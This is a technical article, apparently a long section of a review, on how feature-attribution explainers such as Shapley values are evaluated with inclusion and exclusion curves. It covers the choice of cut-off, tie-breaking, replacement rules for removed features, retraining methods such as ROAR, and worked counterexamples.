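For absolute scores, the benchmark measures the model's accuracy instead of its output. Features with large absolute scores can push the output up or down, so there is no reason to expect removing them to shift it in a particular direction, but accuracy should fall if the model needs them. The benchmark averages each curve over 100 test inputs for each of ten models trained on different splits of the data. Two actions (keep or remove), three orderings and three replacement rules give each explainer 18 separate scores.

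A signed ranking better suits a claim about which features support a prediction. An absolute ranking makes more sense for a claim about which features the model relies on, provided that the test measures something like accuracy. An absolute ranking does not imply that every removal will lower the predicted class's probability, so a test that assumes this does not match the ranking.

### When the winner depends on k

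The curves of two explainers can cross, as they did after about 20 pixels in the handwritten-zero experiment by Ancona and colleagues. Testing at 10 pixels would therefore have ranked the two explainers differently from testing at 50.

A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose a classifier recognises a bicycle from three patches, the handlebar and two wheels. Its probability for "bicycle" is 0 with no patches, 0.6 with only the handlebar, 0.3 with only one wheel, 0.7 with the handlebar and one wheel, and 1 with both wheels, whether or not the handlebar is there. The inclusion results for three rankings are:

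| Ranking | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Inclusion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlebar, wheel, wheel | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wheel, wheel, handlebar | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wheel, handlebar, wheel | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first ranking is twice as good as the second at k = 1, but the second is much better at k = 2. Their areas are equal, so the AUC alone does not distinguish the two explanations. Someone who can show only one patch should choose the handlebar, but the wheels are the better choice for someone who can show two.

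No ranking can be best for both one patch and two, because the best single patch is the handlebar, the best pair leaves it out, and a ranking can only add patches to those it has already chosen. Let T*ₙ be the set of n features that best preserves the prediction. Møller and colleagues state that if T*ₙ lies inside T*ₙ₊₁ for every n, one ranking gives the best set at every size and has the highest inclusion AUC. Otherwise, the ranking with the highest AUC is a compromise between different sizes.

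The condition holds when features contribute separately and their contributions add up, because the best n features are then the n with the largest contributions. Møller and colleagues admit that the condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models. They also argue that anyone who presents a single map of feature importance implicitly assumes it, since the alternative is a different map for each k. This is right for maps used to pick the best set of any size. It doesn't apply to Shapley values themselves, which divide a prediction among the features and don't necessarily identify the best set.

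### The area as an average over random k

Møller and colleagues show that the AUC, calculated as a plain average, is the expected result of a test in which k is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to d. A tester can therefore estimate the AUC from a sample of k values instead of running the model at every one.

They also prove a limit on the error. For an output between 0 and 1 and n different cut-offs drawn at random from d, their theorem implies that

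P( |estimated AUC − AUC| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nt² / (1 − (n − 1)/d) )

For a 224 × 224 image with one feature per pixel, d is 50,176. The formula gives 728 cut-offs, or about 1.5% of the total, for 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.05. For an error of at most 0.1, it gives 184. The number hardly depends on d for large images, so doubling the resolution barely increases it.

This guarantee needs so many points because it makes no assumption about the curve's shape. If the curve only rises or only falls, eleven evenly spaced fractions are enough to guarantee that the trapezoid area is within 0.05 of the true area, because the error in each of the ten intervals is at most half the interval's width times the change across it. Curves for single images can go up and down, but averages over many images are usually smoother, so a short grid is a reasonable way to estimate the area. However,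 it can miss what happens at very small k. On FastSHAP's grid, for example, the first step of 10% already covers about 20 patches.

### Training an explainer on the test

Random cut-offs also make it possible to train an explainer to do well on the test. Møller and colleagues did this with Ra-NEM, a neural network that reads the internal activity of a classifier and ranks the pixels of its input. The classifier itself does not change. Training repeats these steps:

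1. The network gives every pixel a score, and the training program adds random noise to the scores.
2. The program draws a random k and keeps the k pixels with the highest noisy scores.
3. It replaces the other pixels with zeros, blur or noise and runs the classifier.
4. It adjusts the network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the complete image.

Keeping or dropping a pixel is all-or-nothing, so it gives the program no usable gradient. For the adjustment in step 4, the program therefore replaces this choice with a smooth curve centred on the k-th score. The researchers drew six values of k for each image. The test score for a ResNet-50 classifier was 0.520 with one value, 0.607 with six and 0.617 with eight, but training with eight took almost four times as long as with one.

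Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others, using four classifiers. Faithfulness is measured as the insertion AUC, with a blurred baseline, minus the deletion AUC, with a zero baseline. The table compares Ra-NEM with RISE, Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values) and NEMt, an earlier trained explainer that selects a set of pixels without properly ranking them.

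| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.389 | 0.311 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.343 |

Ra-NEM scored highest of the nine methods in the study on three classifiers, but came fifth on VGG16. The researchers suggest that it sometimes picks out the wrong part of an image because it predicts a ranking in one pass, while methods such as RISE test many versions of each image. Testing those versions also makes RISE about 3,000 times slower than Ra-NEM.

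They measured the smallest flip for three of the methods, replacing removed pixels with zeros. On ResNet-50, the predicted class changed after removing an average of 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM, 24.2% with RISE and 31.3% with Integrated Gradients. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%. RISE does better than Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt by this measure, but worse in the table above. The treatment of k may not fully explain this difference, because the two measures also replace missing pixels differently.

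Ra-NEM unsurprisingly does well, since its training rewards almost exactly what the test measures and uses the same replacements. The results are good evidence that other explainers could do better on this test. They don't show that Grad-SHAP estimates Shapley values badly, because Ra-NEM isn't designed to estimate them. Møller and colleagues say that only the order of Ra-NEM's scores is meaningful.

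### Near-ties at the cut-off

A test at a single k depends on which features rank just above and just below the cutoff. If two features there have almost equal Shapley values, a small estimation error can swap them. The area under the full curve (AUC) is less sensitive to this. Swapping the features at ranks k and k + 1 changes the top set only at that k, so for an output between 0 and 1, the swap can change the result at k by as much as 1 but the AUC by at most 1/d.

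In the bicycle example, all three patches have a Shapley value of 1/3, so every order is a correct Shapley ranking. But because the patches interact, the result at k = 2 is either 0.7 or 1, depending on how the tester breaks the tie. Features with equal Shapley values are therefore not necessarily interchangeable in a test.

Software often breaks ties by the order in which the features are stored, which for an image could mean starting at the top left. This matters most for explainers that give many features a score of zero. If a method selects 10% of an image and gives the rest zero, the other 90% is removed or inserted in an arbitrary order, and this makes up most of the curve. Møller and colleagues acknowledge this problem when comparing Ra-NEM with methods that select a set. A simple remedy is to average over several random orders of the tied features.

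Near-ties are also expensive to resolve by sampling. Goldwasser and Hooker derive the approximate number of samples that each of two features needs before a statistical test can confirm their order:

n ≈ ( z / (φᵢ − φⱼ) )² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

Here φᵢ and φⱼ are the estimated Shapley values, σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of the features' sampled contributions, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.1, resolving a gap of 0.01 takes about 770 samples per feature, and resolving a gap of 0.001 takes about 77,000. The StableSHAP method therefore concentrates its samples on the pairs whose order is unclear. For one person in a census dataset, marital status was so far ahead of the other features that the initial 100 samples were enough for it.

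Goldwasser and Hooker tested 30 inputs from each of five tables with 12 to 30 columns. On German Credit, which has 20 columns, their test could not confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. In the best case it confirmed the order of the top six. Close scores are likely to be more common with 196 patches than with so few columns.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a related measure called k-stability. They run an explainer many times on the same input and look at how much the features' scores overlap. The k-stability is the largest k for which every pair among the top k features is clearly separated. In simulations, it fell as they packed more features into the same range of scores. On four tabular datasets with a random forest model, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME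 for 74% to 100% of inputs. k-stability only measures random variation, so an explainer with the same bias on every run can return the same wrong ranking each time and still look perfectly stable.

Other researchers have designed estimators specifically to find the top k features. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the simplest guide, a 95% confidence interval equal to the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√T for T samples. If the intervals of two features on opposite sides of the cut-off overlap, the top set is uncertain. The SHAP@k algorithm takes its next samples from the pair with the largest overlap.

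*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) improves on this by measuring every feature's contribution to the same randomly drawn sets. If some sets make all contributions large, the effect largely cancels when the method compares two features. Overestimating both contributions matters less for finding the top k, as long as the difference between the estimates is right.

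One study found that the estimators that best approximate all the Shapley values are not necessarily the best at finding the top k, or vice versa, so a low mean squared error doesn't guarantee a good result at a particular cut-off. The study measures mistakes by how far the Shapley value of a wrongly included or excluded feature is from the value at the cut-off, so confusing two nearly equal features counts as a small error. This measure is called the "inclusion-exclusion error", but it is unrelated to inclusion and exclusion tests.

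### What to report

A tester who wants a single k should fix it before seeing the results and match it to how people will use the explanation. An image divided into 196 patches has 195 possible cut-offs between empty and complete. If two explainers' curves cross, someone who picks k afterwards can make either explainer look better. The report should therefore include the full curve, to show whether the result depends on k. It should also state the feature size, the rule for ties, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores.

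The plot should also include the curve for a random ranking. Hama and colleagues proved that, without interactions, the average curve for random rankings is a straight line between the two endpoints, but that interactions can move it off that line. In the bicycle example, the area under the straight line is 0.5, but the average area over all possible rankings is 0.567, so the best possible AUC of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. Since the baseline depends on the model and the data, testers have to measure it by running random rankings through the same test.

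Each score needs a confidence interval. Jethani and colleagues give 95% intervals for their AUCs, but when every explainer gets the same images, an interval for the difference between two explainers is more informative. Images that are hard for one explainer are often hard for the other, and taking differences removes this shared variation. Møller and colleagues used a paired test and found that Ra-NEM's leads over RISE on ResNet-50 and over Integrated Gradients on ViT were not significant at their 0.001 level.

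For a trained explainer, the intervals should also account for variation between training runs. Five Ra-NEM networks trained in the same way for ResNet-50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, below the 0.607 in the main comparison. The lowest was only 0.013 ahead of RISE, a third of the lead in the main comparison.

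## What should stand in for a removed feature?

When a tester replaces a removed feature, the altered input may look unlike anything in the model's training data. If the prediction changes, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to a strange input. The explainer's score on an exclusion test improves in both cases.

A model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs can reduce its accuracy much more than the loss of information does. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68% of the complete photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but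 the original network couldn't use it.

Testers deal with this problem in four main ways, which answer different questions:

| Approach | Model that makes the prediction | What the test measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap | The original model | How the model responds to the altered input | The input may be unfamiliar |
| Retrain | New models for each explainer and fraction | How much information about the true label is left | Many training runs |
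| Evaluation model | One separate model | How much information about the original model's output is left | One training run, and an approximate answer |
| Train for missing features | The model in use | How that model responds to missing features | The developer has to train it this way |

### Filling the gap

The simplest replacement is a constant such as zero or the average, but the constant may itself affect the model's output. Hama and colleagues give the example of blood sugar, where zero is a bad choice because it is not a neutral reading. In an image, replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, however important the pixel is. A plain background can also create a new object. If the most important pixels form an oval, inserting them into a grey image may lead the classifier to detect a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred background in their insertion test for this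 reason. However, blur leaves some information in place, so the removed pixels may look unimportant if the classifier is accurate on blurred images.

Replacing features with values from real data can cause trouble too. Hama and colleagues trained a model to predict the mass of particle pairs from the CERN laboratory, and tested explainers by switching features one at a time from one collision's values to another's. All the masses in the data were between 2 and 110 GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. For one pair of collisions, the insertion test gave an area of more than 150 GeV because the model's predictions swung wildly on mixtures of the two. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients scored high because they correctly identified the features that caused these swings, even though the mixtures weren't real collisions.

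Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five replacements for image patches:

- the average colour of the dataset
- pixels from a random training image
- a colour drawn from the same image
- a classical inpainting algorithm called cv2, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap
- a diffusion model, which generates realistic content to fit the surroundings

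When image patches were removed at random and filled in different ways, the diffusion model kept the classifier's probability for the original class highest. Pixels from other training images lowered it steeply because, although each pixel was natural, together they gave the classifier contradictory evidence. Simple replacements disturbed the classifier less when the patches were large, while inpainting worked better when they were small.

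A person can't judge a replacement just by looking at it. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. Patches of average colour confused one, but the other still confidently predicted the right class when they covered much of the image. Its training had included heavily altered images, and it had apparently learned to ignore blank patches.

Blücher and colleagues treat a high probability of the original class as a sign of a reliable replacement. That is reasonable for detecting strange inputs, but inpainting can also restore what the tester meant to remove. If three legs of a dog are visible, a good diffusion model may paint the fourth. This is appropriate for finding out what information the visible patches carry, since they do imply a fourth leg, but less useful for finding out whether the classifier used that leg. Inpainting also takes a lot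 of compute, and each generated patch is only one of many plausible ones, so an accurate average needs several.

### Retraining without the features

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the features and training the model again, a method they called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester runs the explainer on every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network. If the new network's accuracy is low, the explainer found pixels that carried information about the label. If the accuracy hardly falls, either the removed pixels were uninformative or the remaining pixels carried the same information.

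This takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets to test 18 explainers on three image collections, and trained five networks on each one. They found that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

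They also made an artificial dataset to show why retraining is necessary. It has 16 features, and only four of them carry a signal about the label. All 16 share a source of noise:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Here z determines the label, η is the shared noise and ε is independent noise. The vector a is zero for twelve features. Hooker and colleagues tested what they considered the worst possible ranking, which removes those twelve first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

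They take the early fall as a false alarm. But a linear model trained on all 16 features can use the twelve "uninformative" ones to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so removing them brings the noise back. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise with the other four. Retraining therefore correctly shows that the twelve features are unimportant for predicting the label, but wrongly suggests that the original model didn't use them.

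Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR is also biased toward blurry attribution maps. They processed maps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They traced the improvement to this bias, which they found on three image datasets and also in a ROAR variant called ROAD.

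*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an earlier experiment that fits this result. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, removing pixels in the order given by DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients did not lower accuracy until 70% of them were gone. GradCAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, its score rose to about GradCAM's level. This is probably because following a smooth map removes whole regions, while following a grainy one leaves neighbouring pixels that carry the same information. DeepSHAP's poor result is therefore weak evidence that its attributions misrepresent the original network.

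### When other features can take over

Correlated columns cause the same problem in tables. Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, trained simple linear and logistic models, removed the feature with the highest SHAP score from the whole table, and retrained them. F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall, and R² is the share of variation that a regression explains.

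| Dataset | Top feature | Its share of all SHAP scores | With it | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | General health | 19% | F1 = 0.7318 | F1 = 0.7221 |
| Simulated | X6 | 14% | F1 = 0.7899 | F1 = 0.7899 |
| Wine quality | Alcohol | 23% | R² = 0.2921 | R² = 0.2643 |

In the diabetes data, the top feature had almost a fifth of the total attribution score, but removing it lowered F1 by only 0.0097. In the simulated data, F1 was still 0.7899 after a second removal and fell to 0.7539 only after a third. Salih generated this dataset with a standard program that by default includes two features that are exact combinations of others. Removing any two of the features involved in such combinations leaves a linear model with the same information, which would explain why F1 stayed identical to four decimal places.

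In the wine data, a model without the alcohol column can still learn much of the same information from density, because alcohol lowers a wine's density. When Salih removed density as well as alcohol, R² fell from 0.2643 to 0.1453. Someone who looked only at the first removal would conclude that alcohol hardly mattered, while looking only at the second might lead them to credit density alone for information that both columns carry.

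Salih used the same data for training and testing in these experiments, so the scores don't show how well the models work on new cases. Half of the people in the diabetes sample had diabetes, so a model that labels everyone diabetic gets an F1 of 0.667. Late in that experiment, F1 rose from 0.5164 to 0.6716 after a removal. Salih presents this as an improvement, but the model may simply have started to predict diabetes for almost everyone. The small early changes are still a fair illustration of redundancy.

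Hama and colleagues applied ROAR to KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, using the CERN data and Bangalore house prices. They removed between 10% and 100% of the features, replaced them with averages or most common values, retrained the models, and measured their error on new data. Both explainers had done far better than random in the tests without retraining. After retraining, the error rose almost linearly, so removing the supposedly most important features increased it about as much as removing the others. Ranking by signed scores, a control the researchers expected to do worse, did almost as well as ranking by absolute scores.

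They suggest that either the explainers failed to find the important predictors or other features took over. The CERN data does contain redundant features, since only eight of the 16 are independent and the rest can be calculated from them. But strong redundancy alone should keep the error low at first and raise it sharply at the end, so it doesn't fully explain a straight line. The targets also differ, since ROAR measures accuracy over a whole dataset, while the explainers ranked features by their effect on individual predictions.

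### One evaluation model for every subset

An evaluation model avoids most of the cost of retraining. Jethani and colleagues trained one network to handle any set of missing patches and used it to test all eight explainers. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an image x and draw a random set S of patches to keep.
2. Replace the other patches with a mask value that never occurs in real images.
3. Adjust the evaluation model so that its class probabilities for the masked image move closer to the original model's probabilities for the complete image.

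The loss to be minimised is the average of D( f(x) ‖ g(x, S) ), where f is the original model, g is the evaluation model and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible solution is

g(x, S) = E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on S ]

which is the conditional average described earlier. Training a surrogate of this kind took 73 minutes for Imagenette, compared with the hundreds of training runs that ROAR needs.

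Unlike ROAR, this method learns from the original model's outputs instead of the true labels, so it keeps the original model's mistakes. But it still measures the information in the features, which Jethani and colleagues distinguish from the model's "algebraic" dependence, meaning which inputs its calculations use. For the model that returns its first feature and ignores an identical second one, setting the first feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the model uses that feature. An evaluation model still predicts 1, because the first feature's value can be inferred from the second. A retrained model loses no accuracy either, so neither model shows which feature the original model uses.

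The choice of random sets in step 1 also matters. In theory it does not affect the best solution, but a real network learns most about the kinds of sets that occur most often in training. Jethani and colleagues gave every possible set the same probability. With 196 patches, the average set keeps 98, with a standard deviation of 7, so more than 99% of the training sets would keep between 39% and 61% of the image. The evaluation model was meant to solve the problem of testing a model on masking it was not trained on. But the tests run from 0 to 100%, so both ends of the curves still use amounts of masking that almost never occurred in its training.

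Jethani and colleagues used a different training distribution for the surrogate that supplied the value function for FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S. They drew sets of patches with the KernelSHAP weights, which favour very small and very large sets. About 62% of those sets would keep less than 10% or more than 90% of the patches. A simple alternative for an evaluation model is to draw the number of patches uniformly from 0 to 196 and then choose that many at random.

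### Models that can handle missing features

A developer can also train the model itself to handle missing features. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict masked words. Its original training masks only about 15% of the words, and ordinary fine-tuning for a task such as classifying reviews can erase what it learned about masks. They therefore masked words in half of the examples in each training batch, at a rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%, and left the other half complete.

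This did not reduce accuracy on complete texts in any of the 16 datasets, though training took about twice as many passes through the data. With every word masked, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new models matched that guess. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity on masked test examples with its normal range on masked validation examples. Only the new models' activity consistently stayed within that range. This check can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't rule them out.

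Madsen and colleagues object to ROAR because it takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct label through the choice of masked words, and tests a different model from the one people use. Their method avoids all three problems, but it can't test a model that somebody else has already trained in the ordinary way. They haven't extended it to models that generate text from left to right, such as most chatbots, and leave that to future work.

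In their exclusion test, they recalculated the ranking after each round of masking to account for words that became important once others were masked. They scored each explainer by how far its accuracy curve fell below the curve for random masking. On film reviews, masking one word at a time scored 51.6 percentage points, Integrated Gradients 31.8 and plain gradients 12.2. They conclude that explainers based on masking are consistently the most faithful, although on the question-answering dataset bAbI-2, masking one word at a time scored 40.2 and Integrated Gradients 40.3.

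For text, a tester can also delete words without replacing them. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) did this in *TabSHAP* to explain a language model that classifies rows of a table. They wrote each row as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private", and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 or had heart disease. Deleting only the "50" could leave a broken or misleading record, so they deleted the whole field and kept the surrounding instructions unchanged.

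TabSHAP's value function compares the class probabilities from the full row with those from the shortened row:

v(S) = 1 − JSD(P_full, P_S) / ln 2

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2. A feature's score is the average of v over sampled sets that contain it minus the average over sampled sets that don't. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates a Shapley value.

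To test TabSHAP, the researchers then deleted fields in order of importance and tracked the probability of the original class. This probability fell faster with TabSHAP's ranking than with a random ranking or a TreeSHAP ranking from an XGBoost model, which is built from decision trees. That is encouraging, but neither is a strong baseline. The TreeSHAP scores explain a different model, and the comparison includes no other explainer for the language model. The shortened rows are readable, but the fine-tuning, as described, doesn't teach the model to handle missing fields. TabSHAP also uses the same deletion rule as the test, which can give an explainer an advantage.

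### When explainer and test use the same rule

An explainer that removes features also needs a replacement rule. Covert and colleagues list the rules existing explainers use, which are much the same as those used in tests. RISE and CXPlain set features to zero, KernelSHAP averages over other rows of data, and several trained explainers use a surrogate. If an explainer's rule matches the test's, its scores describe the same changes the test makes.

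The model with two identical features shows the effect. An explainer that uses a baseline of zero ranks the first feature above the second, while one that uses the conditional average ties them. In an inclusion test that also replaces missing features with zeros, the zero-baseline ranking has an AUC of 0.75 on the model's output, while the tied ranking averages 0.5 if ties are broken at random. With an ideal evaluation model, both rankings have an AUC of 0.875.

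An explainer's baseline can also match the test's replacement values by accident. Input × Gradient multiplies each feature's value by the model's gradient and requires no baseline. In the CERN insertion tests by Hama and colleagues, it ranked fifth of six explainers when the replacement values came from a similar collision with a very different prediction, but second when they were feature averages. The researchers had rescaled the features so that each average was zero. With averages as replacements, multiplying by a feature's value was therefore the same as multiplying by its distance from the replacement, which probably explains the improvement.

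Jethani and colleagues' comparison of KernelSHAP and KernelSHAP-S on images seems to show the advantage of matching the value function to the evaluation model. KernelSHAP replaced removed features with zeros, while KernelSHAP-S used a surrogate built almost exactly like the evaluation model. KernelSHAP-S did better on all four AUCs, by 0.05 to 0.10. Both used the same estimator, so changing the value function can improve a test score considerably.

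The comparison doesn't show why the score improved. The surrogate may have helped because it resembled the evaluation model, or because zeros are a worse way to explain these classifiers. Estimation error may also have differed, since some value functions are harder to estimate from limited samples. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to repeat the comparison using zeros for removed features in the test. If KernelSHAP then won, matching would be the likely cause, whereas another win for KernelSHAP-S would mean that its advantage doesn't depend on the match.

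Blücher and colleagues ran this kind of crossed experiment with four replacement rules. They calculated Shapley values for 25 patches per image under each rule and tested every set of values under every rule. When the test used average colour, the values based on average colour did better than those based on cv2 inpainting by about 0.04, and when it used cv2, the cv2 values did better by 0.07. Across two test scores and four rules, the values calculated with the same rule as the test were best in six of eight comparisons and within 0.002 of the best in the other two.

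The advantage is therefore real, but in the cv2 test Shapley values scored higher than the other methods even with the worst mismatch. They scored 0.40 with the worst mismatch and 0.47 with the right match. The best method not based on Shapley values, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), scored 0.35. LRP passes the prediction back through the network's layers.

### Does the replacement change the winner?

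Blücher and colleagues also tested explainers that don't use a replacement rule of this kind. They combined their five replacements with four patch sizes and two ResNet-50 networks to make 40 versions of each test, and used each version to rank five explainers and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet images. The exclusion test produced 17 different rankings and the inclusion test 23. In one comparison of three explainers, Integrated Gradients came first in the exclusion test with pixels from training images and last with diffusion inpainting. In the inclusion test, it came last with pixels from training images and first with diffusion inpainting. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing which version of the test to use.

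Part of the reason is that the replacement limits how far a good explainer can beat a random ranking on each test. Let R be the AUC of a random ranking. From there, a good ranking can lower the exclusion AUC by at most R and raise the inclusion AUC by at most 1 − R. If the replacement destroys the prediction almost immediately, R is close to 0 and the exclusion test can't separate good rankings from random ones. If the prediction degrades slowly, R is high and the inclusion test has the same problem. The differences between explainers' curves correlated with R as expected, at 0.88 for exclusion and −0.92 for inclusion.

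To fix this, they subtract the exclusion AUC from the inclusion AUC, which gives the symmetric relevance gain mentioned earlier. R cancels out, and the largest possible score is 1 whatever the replacement. The number of different rankings fell to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the order. The variance of LRP's score over the 40 versions fell from more than 0.01 to 0.0005. This makes the results much easier to compare, but consistent rankings can still be wrong. Some disagreement may even be legitimate, because the 40 versions include two networks and the best explainer for one need not be the best for the other.

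Møller and colleagues got a calmer result. They tested three explainers on the ConvNeXt classifier, replacing pixels with noise, zeros or blur. The score is again the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The scores changed considerably, but the order did not. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.199 with zeros and only 0.063 with blur.

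The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Blücher and colleagues found that a difference between the two AUCs is more stable than either AUC alone, and Møller and colleagues reported only a difference. This explanation works if Møller and colleagues calculated deletion in the usual way, removing the most important pixels first. Under the formula in their paper, which removes the least important pixels first, their score equals twice the insertion AUC, minus one, and R does not cancel.

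The test by Møller and colleagues also had fewer chances to produce a disagreement. Its three explainers can appear in only six orders, while the six entries in the study by Blücher and colleagues can appear in 720. Møller and colleagues also kept the classifier and feature size fixed and did not try inpainting or pixels from other images, two of the replacements that differed most in the other study.

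Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements used in the test, so its first place is also not fully independent of them. Without Ra-NEM, the stable order consists only of RISE beating Integrated Gradients three times on one classifier. Testing Ra-NEM with inpainting, which was not used in its training, would show whether its lead depends on being tested with the replacements it was trained on.

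## Do exact Shapley values get the best test scores?

Exact Shapley values give the best possible inclusion and exclusion scores if each feature contributes separately to the output. If features interact, another ranking of the features can score higher, even when the test uses the same value function as the explainer.

### When the Shapley order is the best possible

A value function is additive if each feature always changes the output by the same amount, whichever other features are present. That amount is then the feature's Shapley value. In an inclusion test with d features, the feature at rank r is present from step r onwards, so its contribution counts at d − r + 1 points on the curve. If cᵣ is the contribution of the feature at rank r, the sum of all the points is

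AUC = (d + 1) × v(none) + Σ (d − r + 1) × cᵣ, for r from 1 to d

This is the plain sum, which orders rankings the same way as the trapezoid area. It is largest when the largest contribution gets the largest multiplier, the second largest gets the next, and so on. If the smaller of two neighbouring contributions comes first, swapping them makes the larger count at one more point and the smaller at one fewer, so the sum rises by the difference between them. Repeating such swaps leads to the Shapley order. In the earlier four-feature example, putting a (3) before b (1.2) raises the sum of the logits by 1.8.

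By the same argument, the reverse of the Shapley order has the lowest possible inclusion AUC. The exclusion AUC of a ranking equals the inclusion AUC of its reverse, so the Shapley order also has the best possible exclusion AUC.

Hama and colleagues extended the inclusion result to increasing functions of additive models. The best-known example is logistic regression, which adds up the features' contributions to a logit and converts the total into a probability. The conversion creates interactions, because the same contribution changes the probability a lot near 0.5 and very little near 1. But the k features with the largest contributions still have the highest total of any k features, and the highest total gives the highest probability. Adding features from largest contribution to smallest therefore makes every point on the inclusion curve as high as possible. The Shapley values of the probability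 put the features in the same order as those of the logit. The same is true of naive Bayes and log-linear models. Integrated Gradients also finds the best order for these models, so it gets the same test scores as exact Shapley values.

These results depend on the value function as well as the model. A linear model is additive with a fixed baseline or a marginal average, but usually not with a conditional average, because a present feature also gives information about correlated missing features. The proof for logistic regression uses a single reference input, so it doesn't cover an average over many rows of data.

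The test must also use the same replacement rule as the Shapley values. Suppose a linear model has one feature with a coefficient of 2 and a value of 1, and another with a coefficient of 1 and a value of 5. Setting each to zero changes the output by 2 and 5, so exact Shapley values for a baseline of zero would rank the second feature higher. That order would be wrong for a test that adds the same amount of noise to each feature, because the noise changes the output twice as much for the first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that when testers add noise to a linear model's features, the methods that do best on both tests score features by their coefficients alone, as plain gradients do.

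### How interactions change the best order

Hama and colleagues also derived a formula for the AUC with interactions. For a set of features u, let Δᵤ be the part of the output that appears only when every member of u is present. For a single feature, this is the change from adding it to an empty input. For a pair, it is the change from adding both, minus their two separate effects. Then

AUC = Σ ( d − last(u) + 1 ) × Δᵤ, over all sets u

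where last(u) is the rank of the lowest-ranked member of u. For the empty set, last(u) is 0 and Δᵤ is v(none). An interaction counts only once its last member has been added. A good ranking therefore completes positive interactions early and leaves at least one member of each negative interaction until late. The Shapley value takes no account of this timing and divides each Δᵤ equally among the members of u.

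Their counterexample has three features with separate effects of 3, 2 and 1, and an interaction of −1.5 between features 1 and 2. The output is 0 when no features are present. Splitting the interaction equally between features 1 and 2 gives Shapley values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1. The table gives the output at each step and the sums for all six orders.

| Order | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Inclusion sum | Exclusion sum |
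|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 11 |

Once feature 1 is present, feature 2 adds only 0.5, while feature 3 adds 1. The best inclusion order therefore puts feature 3 second, although its Shapley value is the lowest. A counterexample like this requires at least three features.

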